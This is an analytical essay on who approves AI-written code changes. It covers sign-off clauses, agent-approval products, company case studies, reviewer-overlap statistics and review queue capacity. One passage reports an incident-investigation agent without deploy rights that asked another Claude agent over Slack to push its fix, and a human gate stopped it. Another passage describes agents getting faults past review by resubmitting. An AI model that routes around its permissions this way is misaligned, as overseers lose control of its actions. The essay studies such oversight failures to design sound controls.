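If most developers think they can't check every line, a rule that requires them to certify that they did will produce false signatures. A better rule would have them certify something narrower that they can truthfully confirm.

The Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by" line, which only a person may add, is a good model because it makes a precise claim about where the code came from. Other people can sometimes check that claim, for instance by finding the same code in a product with an incompatible licence. The line does not certify that the patch works, so the maintainer has to judge that separately.

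A firm's signers need to certify different facts, but their statements can be just as specific. The owner of the shop's billing code might sign this: "I compared the new totals with the ten example invoices, read the lines that calculate tax, and know how to turn the change off." If customers later receive wrong invoices, an incident review can check each part of that statement, which it couldn't do if the owner had only written "Approved."

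The statement should concentrate on questions that tests cannot answer, such as whether the change does what the business wanted and whether the tests check the right thing. Without such guidance, reviewers may focus more on tidying the code than on finding faults. *Where Accountability Lives* cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, done before coding agents existed, in which 14% of the comments concerned defects and 29% suggested code improvements.

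Written rules may change behaviour even where no gate enforces them. According to research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), adopting an AI policy is associated with more disclosure of AI use and longer review discussions in open-source projects. However, the projects that write a policy may already have been more careful.

### Responsibility without control

Suppose the code owner for billing has two hours a day for reviews and agents submit 40 changes a day, which leaves three minutes for each. The owner can reject any change but doesn't have time to understand them all. When one miscalculates the tax, the log will list the owner as the person who approved it.

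The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in this position takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, because they were the nearest human operator.

*Where Accountability Lives* summarises a 2026 paper by Romanchuk and Bondar, which describes what goes wrong before the failure. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a situation in which an organisation makes a decision although nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. This results in "ritual review", in which someone approves or rejects a change without understanding it. The code owner has the authority but lacks the capacity. A more careful code owner would not help, since nobody can study a payment change properly in three minutes.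 Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, so how common the condition is remains unknown.

One reply is that a named signer still has a reason to refuse. Someone who expects to explain an outage in person is more likely than one of eight committee members to ask for a smaller change or another test. The signer can also stop a change without proving that it is faulty, just by saying that they can't understand it in the time they have.

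The reply is convincing only where signers can refuse without much trouble. If managers treat every refusal as a delay, signers get into trouble far more often for refusing than for approving. Some indirect evidence suggests that participation in review matters. In three open-source projects studied by McIntosh and colleagues, components whose changes got little or no discussion had more defects after release. But this is a correlation, and it doesn't show that putting a name on an approval makes people more careful.

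A firm can make refusal easier by letting signers return any change that is too large to understand and counting the return as a completed review. After an incident, the reviewers should ask how much time and information the signer had before asking why the signer missed the fault. But signers who fear blame may demand unnecessary tests, so a team needs a way to get a second opinion.

### What vendors' terms require and what the record shows

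Companies that sell coding agents also assign responsibility to the agents' users. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber compared what vendors' terms require with what the products enforce and record. They collected 121 items, some duplicates, including documentation for four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They examined nine points in the work, from assigning a task to deployment.

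The terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output before using it. Farrag and Saber searched three documents that apply to GitHub's large customers and found no such explicit duty, although general law may still impose one. The collected documentation describes no record showing whether a user did the required check. An approval shows only that an account with the necessary rights approved the change.

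Farrag and Saber classify each check by two questions: does the product refuse to continue without it, and does a person perform it? The answers are independent, as these examples show:

| | A person performs the check | An agent performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| **The product compels it** | A code owner must approve before the merge | An agent's approval satisfies the merge requirement |
| **The product does not compel it** | A colleague reads the change voluntarily | An agent leaves comments that nobody has to answer |

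A firm that asks only whether approval is mandatory could mistake an agent's approval for a person's. Of the 18 checking mechanisms in the study, 15 require a check. At the merge, two of the four tools require a person to act. For the third, the vendor documents an agent that can approve changes below a set risk level, and the fourth only gives advice.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers what vendors publish, not what users do. An independent reader's classifications agreed well with the originals, but this test covered only 13 mechanisms. More seriously, other readers refuted five of the study's eight claims that something was missing from the documentation. The missing record of users' checks could also be on a page the study did not collect.

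A vendor's terms divide responsibility between the vendor and the customer, so a firm shouldn't rely on them to decide which of its employees must check a change. The firm has to name that person itself, and a short statement from the signer can supply the record that an approval lacks.

### When an approval lapses or nobody can sign

An approval should apply to one version of a change. If the agent then alters the code, the tests or the settings, the signer has not approved what will go live. GitHub can cancel an approval automatically when new edits arrive, but it does not check whether the team has moved the change to a stricter tier or whether the test results came from an older version, so the written rule has to cover those cases.

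Cancelling an approval whenever the code changes makes more work for the signer. If AI-generated code takes more rounds of review, a signer who approves early may have to approve the same change several times and will probably read less each time. It helps if the signer waits until the agent has finished and if later rounds show only what changed since the last approval. Merging unrelated work from the shared branch need not cancel the approval if the tests pass again, unless someone edits the approved lines to resolve a conflict.

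Approvals should also have a time limit. A signer may approve the tax fix believing that only the shop's own website uses the calculation, but two weeks later a partner's system may use it too.

When nobody is available to sign, the safest default is to wait. A rule that approves a change automatically after two days without an answer lets changes through without sign-off when the signer is on holiday, and busy signers would learn that they can clear their queue by ignoring it. Each part of the code therefore needs a deputy who meets the same conditions as the owner. If only one person understands billing, the rule can't fix that, and the firm has to train a second person. Emergencies can follow the separate procedure in the example firm's charter.

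### A model clause

The example firm could adopt the following text for changes above its lightest risk tier:

| Part | Text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This rule covers code, scripts that alter production data, feature flags, and agents' instructions and permissions, whether a person or an agent wrote the change. | Amazon traced its December disruption to access controls, which a rule about code would not cover. |
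| Signer | A code owner or named deputy signs, using an account that no agent can use. The firm reserves working time for this. | A signer without time has authority but not capacity. |
| Number | One signature is enough if the change can be undone. Otherwise a second person checks the recovery plan and signs for that plan only. | Two people with the same question tend to rely on each other. |
| Authors | Anyone who requested the change, edited it, decided what it should do or set up the automation that produced it may not sign. | An author is likely to repeat the mistake that led to a wrong request. |
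| Examination | The signer compares the result with the request, reads the lines that affect money, personal data or access, checks test results that the agent could not alter, and confirms how to undo the change. The signer records these checks in a sentence or two. | The signer can truthfully certify this much, and an incident review can verify it. |
| Refusal | The signer may refuse a change or return it as too large. The team may ask its engineering manager to find another qualified signer, who must see the reasons for the refusal. | The team gets a second opinion without being able to hide the first. |
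| Lapse | An approval covers one version. It lapses if anyone alters the code, tests or settings, if the risk tier rises, if the evidence proves wrong, or after five working days. | The signature should describe what goes live. |
| Absence | If nobody can sign within one working day, the engineering manager looks for another qualified signer. The change waits until one signs. Only the emergency procedure overrides this. | Silence shows that nobody has decided. |

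Before adopting the clause, the firm can check its last 50 changes in those tiers for any that would have had no eligible signer. If the same engineer requested, designed and owned most of the billing changes, the firm can name a deputy for billing or have someone else write the requests before the rule stops a release.

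## Deciding whether an agent may approve a change

The example firm's charter requires sign-off only for changes above the lightest risk tier, but a colleague must still approve every change within that tier. If 240 of the firm's 600 weekly changes are in the tier and each takes ten minutes to review, colleagues spend 40 hours a week on them. Several vendors now sell agents that could give these approvals instead. Before using one, the firm needs to know which problems the agent misses and whether anything else would catch them.

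### Commenting, blocking and approving

If an agent can only comment, the author may ignore its findings, and the colleague who approves the change may still see a fault the agent misses. If the agent can block a merge, the change has to satisfy both the agent and the colleague. False alarms then delay work, but missed faults leave the firm no worse off than it was without the agent, as long as the colleague keeps reading carefully. If the agent's approval counts towards the merge requirement, it can replace the colleague's, and a fault the agent misses may go live without any person having looked at the code.

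A good record in one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do another. Benjamin Stark of Ona, a company that sells coding-agent software, reports that developers accepted 88% of the comments from Ona's reviewing agent. Ona then asked whether the agent could approve some pull requests outright. The acceptance rate can't show this, because it leaves out the problems the agent missed.

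Often only a setting separates the three jobs. An Anthropic course available in August 2026 describes a reviewing agent whose findings neither approve nor block a change, and a code owner still has to approve it. But the agent also publishes a count of its findings by severity, and a platform engineer can use that count to block merges.

### What the products allow

On September 1, 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that Copilot's approval can count towards a repository's required approvals. Copilot can therefore replace the only human reviewer in a repository that requires one approval, while a repository that requires two still needs one from a person.

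The feature is off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide. Organisation administrators can turn it on for all repositories or for chosen ones, or leave the decision to each repository's administrators, who can also limit Copilot to certain file paths. When new commits arrive, GitHub cancels Copilot's approval. Each Copilot review now also assesses whether the change is ready to approve, even with approvals turned off, but this assessment doesn't count towards the approval requirement.

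GitHub does not say in its announcements whether Copilot's approval counts on pull requests by Copilot's own cloud agent. An administrator should test this with a harmless change before turning approvals on.

Anthropic launched its version, Claude Approvals, in beta on November 23, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) explains that the team writes its approval policy in a file in the repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person for others, based on the findings of Anthropic's reviewing agent or on categories the team describes in ordinary language. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which the agent records its decisions but they don't take effect. It also warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

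Claude Approvals becomes active once a connected repository has a policy file on its default branch, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Unless an administrator disables it, merging that one text file lets an agent approve changes, and a later edit to the file can widen what the agent may approve. The example firm should make the platform lead and the security lead joint owners of the file and never let an agent approve changes to it. If the team also uses GitHub's automatic merging, a pull request can be merged without a person touching it, according to documentation cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

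Spargo writes in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that the policy can also determine whether a change's author counts as one of the required human approvers. A firm with a sign-off rule like the example firm's should not count the author.

Cursor's agent can approve pull requests below a set level of risk. Cursor also has a separate classifier that judges whether an agent's individual actions are safe before they run. Because the classifier only judges safety, its results are weak evidence of how well the approving agent finds faults in a finished change.

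A firm still has to decide which changes an agent may approve, whichever product it buys. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how the software company Customer.io does this. Its system first assesses how complex and risky a change is, and if the change touches several areas, it uses the highest risk among them. It then considers tests, feature flags and rollback plans, which can raise confidence in a change but don't make it any simpler. Only people may approve changes to architecture or infrastructure.

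### The Claude Code team's tiers

Anthropic's Claude Code team already merges some changes without a human approver. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two colleagues, October 15, 2026) describes the process. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the changed lines without having seen the work that produced them. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks security. An unresolved finding blocks the merge.

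A classifier then reads the change and sets its risk level. The examples in this table come from @IT:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

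A second classifier can require a person even when the risk level doesn't. Some paths always need a person, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Billing is one such path, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's critique of the process.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests it merged more than doubled, and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%.

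These results are encouraging, but they don't show what happens when a team removes human approval. They combine all risk levels, including changes that one or two people approved. The team also moved most of the reading to agents and invested heavily in ways to undo mistakes. Either of these could have lowered the revert rate, as could a larger share of small, safe changes. The revert rate can also miss faulty changes, because a team with feature flags can turn off a faulty feature instead of reverting the code.

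The total number of reverts may also have gone up, since twice as many merges at 60% of the old revert rate produce 1.2 times as many reverts. Both published figures are minimums, so the real total could be higher or lower than in June. To isolate the effect of human approval, the team would have to send a random half of its low-risk changes to a person for approval and compare the two halves.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. When it launched its reviewing agent for customers on March 9, 2026, it told them in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), "It won't approve PRs — that's still a human call." In August, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, still described human engineers as "owning final approval" in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. But the same article describes logs of automated approvals, of which people reviewed only a sample,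 so at least some changes had no human approver by then. The October post explicitly described automated approval on one team, and Anthropic began selling it in November. The March statement was about a product, so it doesn't strictly contradict what the Claude Code team did later, but a customer who wrote it into a policy as a lasting guarantee would have had to rewrite that policy within nine months.

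### Intercom and Vercel

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports that an agent approves over 19% of the pull requests in its two main codebases with no human reviewer. The company's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a set of smaller agents that each check one thing, such as whether the code matches its stated purpose or is safe. They also trace a change's effects into other files. When Intercom tried the system on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line wording change that contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they saw the contradiction. The agent does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

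Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, and none of the ones the agent approved had to be reverted. That is a small sample for measuring reverts. Intercom reverts 0.53% of its AI-written backend changes, and at that rate a batch of 100 would have no reverts 59% of the time. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 pull requests went from writing to production with no human involvement.

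Intercom compares that 0.53% with 5.39% for backend code written by people. This compares who wrote the code, not who approved it, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. The company also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, but it was changing its whole way of working at the time.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, gives a more useful comparison in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. It reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is accurate, but two reverts are too few to rule out a difference. Even if skipping review doubled the revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 8% of the time.

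Vercel's classifier has to quote lines from the change before it rates the risk, and it rates the change low if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This keeps an author from lowering the rating with a reassuring title. But the classifier could miss a fault like the one in Intercom's wording change, where the evidence was in another file. Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards high ratings, and it rates 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk.

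During Vercel's experiment, only one rollback was connected to an incident. The classifier had rated that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

### Monperrus's prediction and what two reviewers miss

In a June 2026 preprint, the software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus argued that inspection by agents will replace human review. Companies like Intercom and Vercel give the prediction some support, at least for low-risk changes, and agents can read far more code than people. Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. But this would be true of any company where people approve every change, no matter how well they review.

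Suppose that agents do become better than people at finding faults, and that an agent misses 20 of 100 faulty changes while a person misses 50. It seems natural to keep the agent and drop the person. Whether that is wise depends on how many of the agent's 20 misses the person would have caught:

| Of the 20 faults the agent misses, the person | Both miss | Lost if the person stops reviewing |
|---|---|---|
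| Catches all 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches half, as expected if misses are independent | 10 | 10 |
| Catches none | 20 | 0 |

The firm can't determine which row it is in from the two miss rates alone. The combined miss rate is the agent's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second reviewer also misses. The second reviewer's overall skill matters only through its effect on that share. A second agent that also misses 20 faults, 18 of them the same ones, leaves 18 undetected. If the misses of the person who misses 50 are independent of the agent's, that person leaves only 10 undetected and is the better second reviewer, despite missing more faults overall.

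Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, since some faults are harder for everybody to find. Suppose half the faults are easy and half hard. The agent misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the person misses 30% and 70%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 50%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss 1.5% of the easy faults and 24.5% of the hard ones, or 13% overall.

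### Whether agents share blind spots

Anthropic divides reviews among agents that each have a narrow task. Clinton claims that such agents don't share biases and blind spots. paddo disagrees, because every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is a version of Claude, and "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it." When paddo had models repeat real programming tasks, one Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. Those tasks involved writing code, though, and a model may be better at spotting a mistake than at avoiding it.

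The blogger also had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude, when asked to check, agreed was real. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were not in the version Claude reviewed. Claude also ran at medium effort. More importantly, paddo gives no figures for a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. In that case, the gain would come from reviewing the code twice rather than from using a different model.

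Clinton reports that Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site, claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks of the time, so the figure is a more direct estimate of how much the new reviews catch that the earlier checks missed. It may be too high for future bugs, because Anthropic gives the reviewing agents information about past incidents.

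A wrong decision can also spread from one agent to another. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates incidents but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change, but a third Claude agent in its place might have found the request as reasonable as the first two did.

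A second model from another company is cheap to add and worth having for any path where an agent's approval counts. The firm should still measure how much the two models' misses overlap, because models trained on similar material may miss similar things.

### Team knowledge and someone to answer for the decision

Wang notes that a second purpose of review is to spread understanding of the code through the team. Catch rates don't measure this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head.

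Even before agents, probably no one person understood all the code in most large codebases. A part of the code that nobody understands is a more serious problem. If an online shop has to stop its agents on a Friday evening, someone must be able to repair the tax calculation without them. A firm can check this once a quarter by asking the engineer on call to explain a recently merged change and undo it unaided. If nobody can do this for some part of the code, people should resume reviewing changes to that part until somebody can.

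For changes that no person approved, the Claude Code team assigns responsibility by the rule "You land it, you own it." Intercom also holds the engineer who ships a change accountable, and expects that engineer to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. This works as long as an engineer ships the change, but when an agent starts work on a schedule, writes a change and has another agent approve it, nobody ships it in the ordinary sense. As in the sign-off clause, whoever set up the schedule can count as the author, but the firm should also record which policy board members voted to let the agent approve that class of change, because they are answerable for the rule. The person who landed the change is still responsible for watching it.

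Removing people from review can also remove the natural limit on how long it lasts. One pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A limit also reduces the risk that an agent gets a fault approved by resubmitting the change repeatedly. If each review independently has an 80% chance of catching a fault that the author hasn't repaired, the chance that the fault passes at least one review is 49% over three reviews and 89% over ten. The gate should therefore keep earlier findings open until someone resolves them, as the Claude Code team's does.

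### Running a trial

Ona spent two weeks identifying pull requests on which the human reviewer had added nothing beyond approval. They were small changes that passed their tests and touched no sensitive areas or infrastructure, and Ona based its policy on them. It doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low-risk. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a reviewer may add nothing because the change was fine or because they didn't read it. The example firm can learn more with the following trial:

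1. **Set the terms.** The policy board chooses a few file paths in the lightest tier, such as help pages and internal reports. It fixes the agent's version, the approval policy, the largest change the agent may approve and the rules for stopping.
2. **Observe for four weeks.** The agent records its decisions, and colleagues approve changes as usual without seeing them. Colleagues who saw the agent's opinion first might simply agree with it.
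3. **Examine the disagreements.** An engineer who doesn't know who decided what judges each change on which the agent and the colleague differed. The most important cases are those where the agent would have approved a change in which the colleague found a real fault. The engineer also reads a random sample of changes that both approved.
4. **Plant faults.** The security team prepares 100 changes with known faults. Some should look routine but reach further than they appear to, and some should be malicious. The agent and a colleague each review them separately, and the platform team makes sure that none can merge.
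5. **Let approvals count on the chosen paths.** A person still reads a random tenth of the approved changes after the merge. Another random tenth of eligible changes goes to a colleague before the merge, as a comparison group.
6. **Widen slowly.** The board adds paths one at a time and repeats the observation period for each.

Clinton writes that new reviewing agents at Anthropic only post comments for human approval until they have earned trust, and that the security team tries to get malicious changes past them.

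The planted faults show how often the agent and the colleague miss the same fault, which can't be worked out from their separate miss rates. If the agent misses 20 of the 100 and the colleague misses 12 of those 20, their combined miss rate is 12%, and dropping the colleague would let through eight more faults. With 20 misses in 100, the agent's true miss rate for faults of this kind could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults, but the agent should see the repository as it was before the incident, or it may find the later repair in the project's history.

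The firm should agree on stopping rules before the agent approves anything, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent approves a change with a serious fault | The engineer on call turns off its approvals at once. The agent returns to observe-only mode until it catches that fault and similar ones. |
| The vendor changes the model, or the firm edits the policy | The agent reviews the planted faults again before its approvals count. |
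| The revert rate on the chosen paths is clearly above that of the comparison group | The policy board removes the paths responsible. |
| The share of changes the agent approves rises sharply within a week | The platform team checks whether authors have begun to split or describe changes differently. |

For the second event, the firm can copy the Claude Code team, which turns every past incident into a test for its reviewing agent. According to paddo, the team keeps a change to the agent's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the agent's score.

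### What 300 clean approvals establish

Suppose the agent would have approved 150 changes a week during the observation period, and the firm finds no serious error in the first 300. By the earlier calculation for clean runs, the rate of serious errors among such approvals is probably below 1%. This holds only if serious faults have had time to appear and the changes are reasonably independent, since 300 corrections from a single stored instruction are closer to one test than to 300.

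An upper limit of 1% may not be low enough. At 150 approvals a week, it would allow up to 78 serious errors a year, while saving colleagues 25 hours a week. The actual error rate may be far lower, but the firm would need about 3,000 clean approvals, or 20 weeks' worth, to lower the limit to 0.1%. For help pages, where even a bad error is easy to correct, 300 clean approvals may be enough.

The 300 approvals also give almost no information about whether the agent can detect a serious fault; only the planted faults test that. If one in 1,000 changes on the chosen paths contains a serious fault, an agent that approved everything without reading it would have a 74% chance of a clean run of 300. At one in 200, the chance would still be 22%. The clean run is mostly evidence that the firm chose safe paths. That is a good reason to stop having people review changes on those paths, but not a reason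 to let the agent approve changes to payment code.

The result also applies only to the version of the agent that the firm tested. It does not show whether the agent is better or worse than the colleagues it would replace, who may also have made 300 approvals without a serious error.

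## Matching approval requirements to reviewers' capacity

Every approval that a policy board requires takes reviewers' time. If the approvals take more time than reviewers have, changes wait, or reviewers approve them without reading them.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) uses the theory of constraints to explain the problem. This management theory holds that speeding up any step except the slowest doesn't raise a system's output. The paper puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the work of delivering software. When agents speed up that part, changes pile up waiting for human review.

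*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) collected documents on how agents affect pull requests, and the problem their writers named most often was review capacity. According to the study, when the open-source project Ghostty introduced its AI policy, it noted that the effort of writing code no longer holds back careless contributions.

### Why waits grow steeply near full load

Suppose a pool of reviewers can finish 100 reviews in an eight-hour day. The simplest queue formula gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

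mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 arrivals a day, the result is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Arrivals per day | Spare capacity per day | Average time until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 80 | 20 | 24 minutes |
| 95 | 5 | 96 minutes |
| 99 | 1 | 8 working hours |
| 120 | None | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 20 a day |

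Changes don't arrive evenly, and reviewers need spare capacity to clear the backlog when many arrive at once. If a pool of reviewers can handle 100 changes a day and ten extra arrive one morning, it needs half a day to catch up when it normally receives 80 a day, but two days when it normally receives 95.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average rate, that they join a single queue, and that many reviews are short and a few are long. It also treats the pool as one reviewer who needs 4.8 minutes per change. For ten full-time reviewers who each need 48 minutes, the average time from arrival to completed review is 58 minutes at 80 arrivals and 127 minutes at 95.

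Agents can submit work in bursts, which makes arrivals less regular than the formula assumes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) checks its simulated review queue against another formula that also accounts for how irregular arrivals and review times are. Under that formula, if bursts triple the variance of the gaps between arrivals, the wait before review doubles. At 95 arrivals, the total time for waiting and review would rise from 96 minutes to about three hours.

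Agents also work at night. If 80 changes arrive evenly over 24 hours, 53 are waiting when the reviewers start in the morning, and they take almost six hours to clear the queue.

A crowded queue also discourages careful review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking AI output and notes that each extra minute on one item delays everything behind it. Suppose each review in the example pool takes 5% longer. The average time rises from 24 minutes to about 32 at 80 arrivals, and from 96 minutes to more than four working days at 95. In a pool that busy, a slightly more careful reviewer will seem to be causing the delay, and colleagues will probably say so. A firm that wants careful review should plan to use no more than about 80% of its reviewers' capacity.

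### How much volume the tiers allow

The example firm merges 120 changes a day. If its reviewers could do only 100 reviews, a rule of one review per change would leave another 100 changes waiting after every five-day week. Suppose the policy board instead requires no review for 55% of changes, one for 35% and two for 10%. The average change then needs

0.55 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.55 reviews

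At 120 changes a day, the pool gets 66 reviews and the average time falls to 14 minutes. It reaches 80 reviews a day at 145 changes. The pool is full again at about 182 changes, and beyond that the tiers no longer prevent a backlog. If agents doubled the firm's output to 240 changes a day, those changes would need 132 reviews, and the backlog would grow by 32 reviews a day.

Even these figures are too hopeful, because the changes that no longer need review are mostly the quick ones. Suppose reviewing one of them took half as long as the average review. The remaining reviews must then take 1.6 times the old average, and the limit drops from 182 changes a day to about 113. The firm's 120 changes would still be too many. (Kang's estimate of the speed that tiers preserve gives each tier a fixed share, so it can't show this effect.)

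An average across all reviewers can also hide a backlog in one part of the code. If the billing code has one owner who can do ten reviews a day and gets twelve, billing changes pile up even when everyone else has time to spare.

### A company that doubled its output

One company's experience shows what can happen when output outgrows review. In June 2025, managers at the company, which sells software to other businesses, ordered engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published in July 2026, Hao He and five colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use AI tools with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

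Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's own output to 1.46 times its earlier level and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase.

As the load per reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number with comments still grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and that the extra pull requests went through without it.

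Delays followed the same pattern. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure later fell. For pull requests with a commented review, the same figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The company got faster overall mainly by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review.

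He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, which could mean more rejections or more abandoned experiments. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Automated reviews also spread during those months, so the lower revert share doesn't show that the lost human review was worthless.

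Developers chose when to start using AI and how much, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, and the researchers consider its gains an upper bound for other firms.

Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers, found much worse results. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that, in Faros's data, incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams moved from low to high AI use, and the median review took over five times as long. Heavy AI adopters may differ from other teams in many ways, but these figures are a reason not to rely on one company's flat revert rate.

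### Honeycomb's busiest days

Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, counted incidents. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges to the company's main codebase on peak weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Fong-Jones and Murphey (2026), who work at Honeycomb, say the level has held steady since. The average over all days is about half the peak. The company does not credit AI with the whole increase, because it was also hiring engineers and moving people to new products at the time.

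Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes the changes that made this volume bearable. The company releases every hour, so a bad change usually stays in production for less than an hour. In late March, it moved to a faster test system, which halved build time while the number of builds doubled. Engineers put risky changes behind feature flags, and bots tell the people affected what just shipped.

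Agents comment on pull requests, but people still make every approval decision, and the company wants them to object loudly. In one case, the reviewing agent reported a severe timing bug that could not occur in that part of the code. A senior engineer who knew the code dismissed the finding and then rejected the whole change as too complicated for its benefit.

Honeycomb had no spectacular failure caused by AI, but incidents became much more common. There were about 18.5 per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. In the first quarter of 2026, merges were 2.5 times their old level and incidents only 1.7 times. In the second quarter, incidents were 2.9 times their old level. The two quarters average 42.5 incidents, close to the 46 that would be expected if incidents rose as fast as merges. The failure rate per merge was therefore roughly constant, but there were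 many more incidents to handle, and Honeycomb reports real strain on the teams that handled them.

The revert figures are harder to interpret because Honeycomb's two posts give different merge counts. One reports one to three reverts on a typical workday with about 70 merged changes, which would be 1.4% to 4.3%. The other gives an average of 42 merges per weekday in June, which would make the range 2.4% to 7.1%. Neither post reports how long changes waited for review or how often reviewers sent them back, so the case doesn't show whether reviewers kept up.

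The company still plans to reduce human review. Its goal is to merge at least 25% of pull requests without human review by the end of 2026, with a change failure rate below 3% (Majors and Nakashima, 2026, *AI Norms & Values, Part 2 of 3*). Majors and Nakashima also say that the workload from incidents already needs correcting, and a limit on the failure rate alone would not correct it.

### What each remedy costs

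A firm with too much to review can reduce the work, spread it over more people or do less of it per change:

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | Cost in oversight | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer changes | Removes reviews entirely | None | A manager has to answer for what the firm doesn't build |
| Smaller changes | Shorter reviews, but more of them | Nobody may examine the whole | Several people approve parts of one feature |
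| A limit on agents' open work | Tasks wait before the agent starts | Low, unless people bundle changes to stay under the limit | Authors can keep track of what they submit |
| Better evidence with each change | Shorter reviews | Reviewers may trust the evidence and skip the code | Authors have to check their own work first |
| More reviewers | More capacity | New reviewers know the code less well | Each person may expect another to catch the fault |
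| Lighter tiers | Fewest reviews per change | Faults that only a person would catch go live | Responsibility moves to whoever set the tier |

The best evidence on what reviewers themselves find useful is in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, which surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Respondents said which remedies they had used or seen, and then picked the two most helpful. Dividing the second figure by the first shows roughly how popular each remedy was among people who knew it:

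| Remedy | Used or seen | In the top two | Top two, among those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Blocking very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

These are opinions, and the study didn't test whether any remedy catches more faults. People who used AI to review had slightly more trouble with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it.

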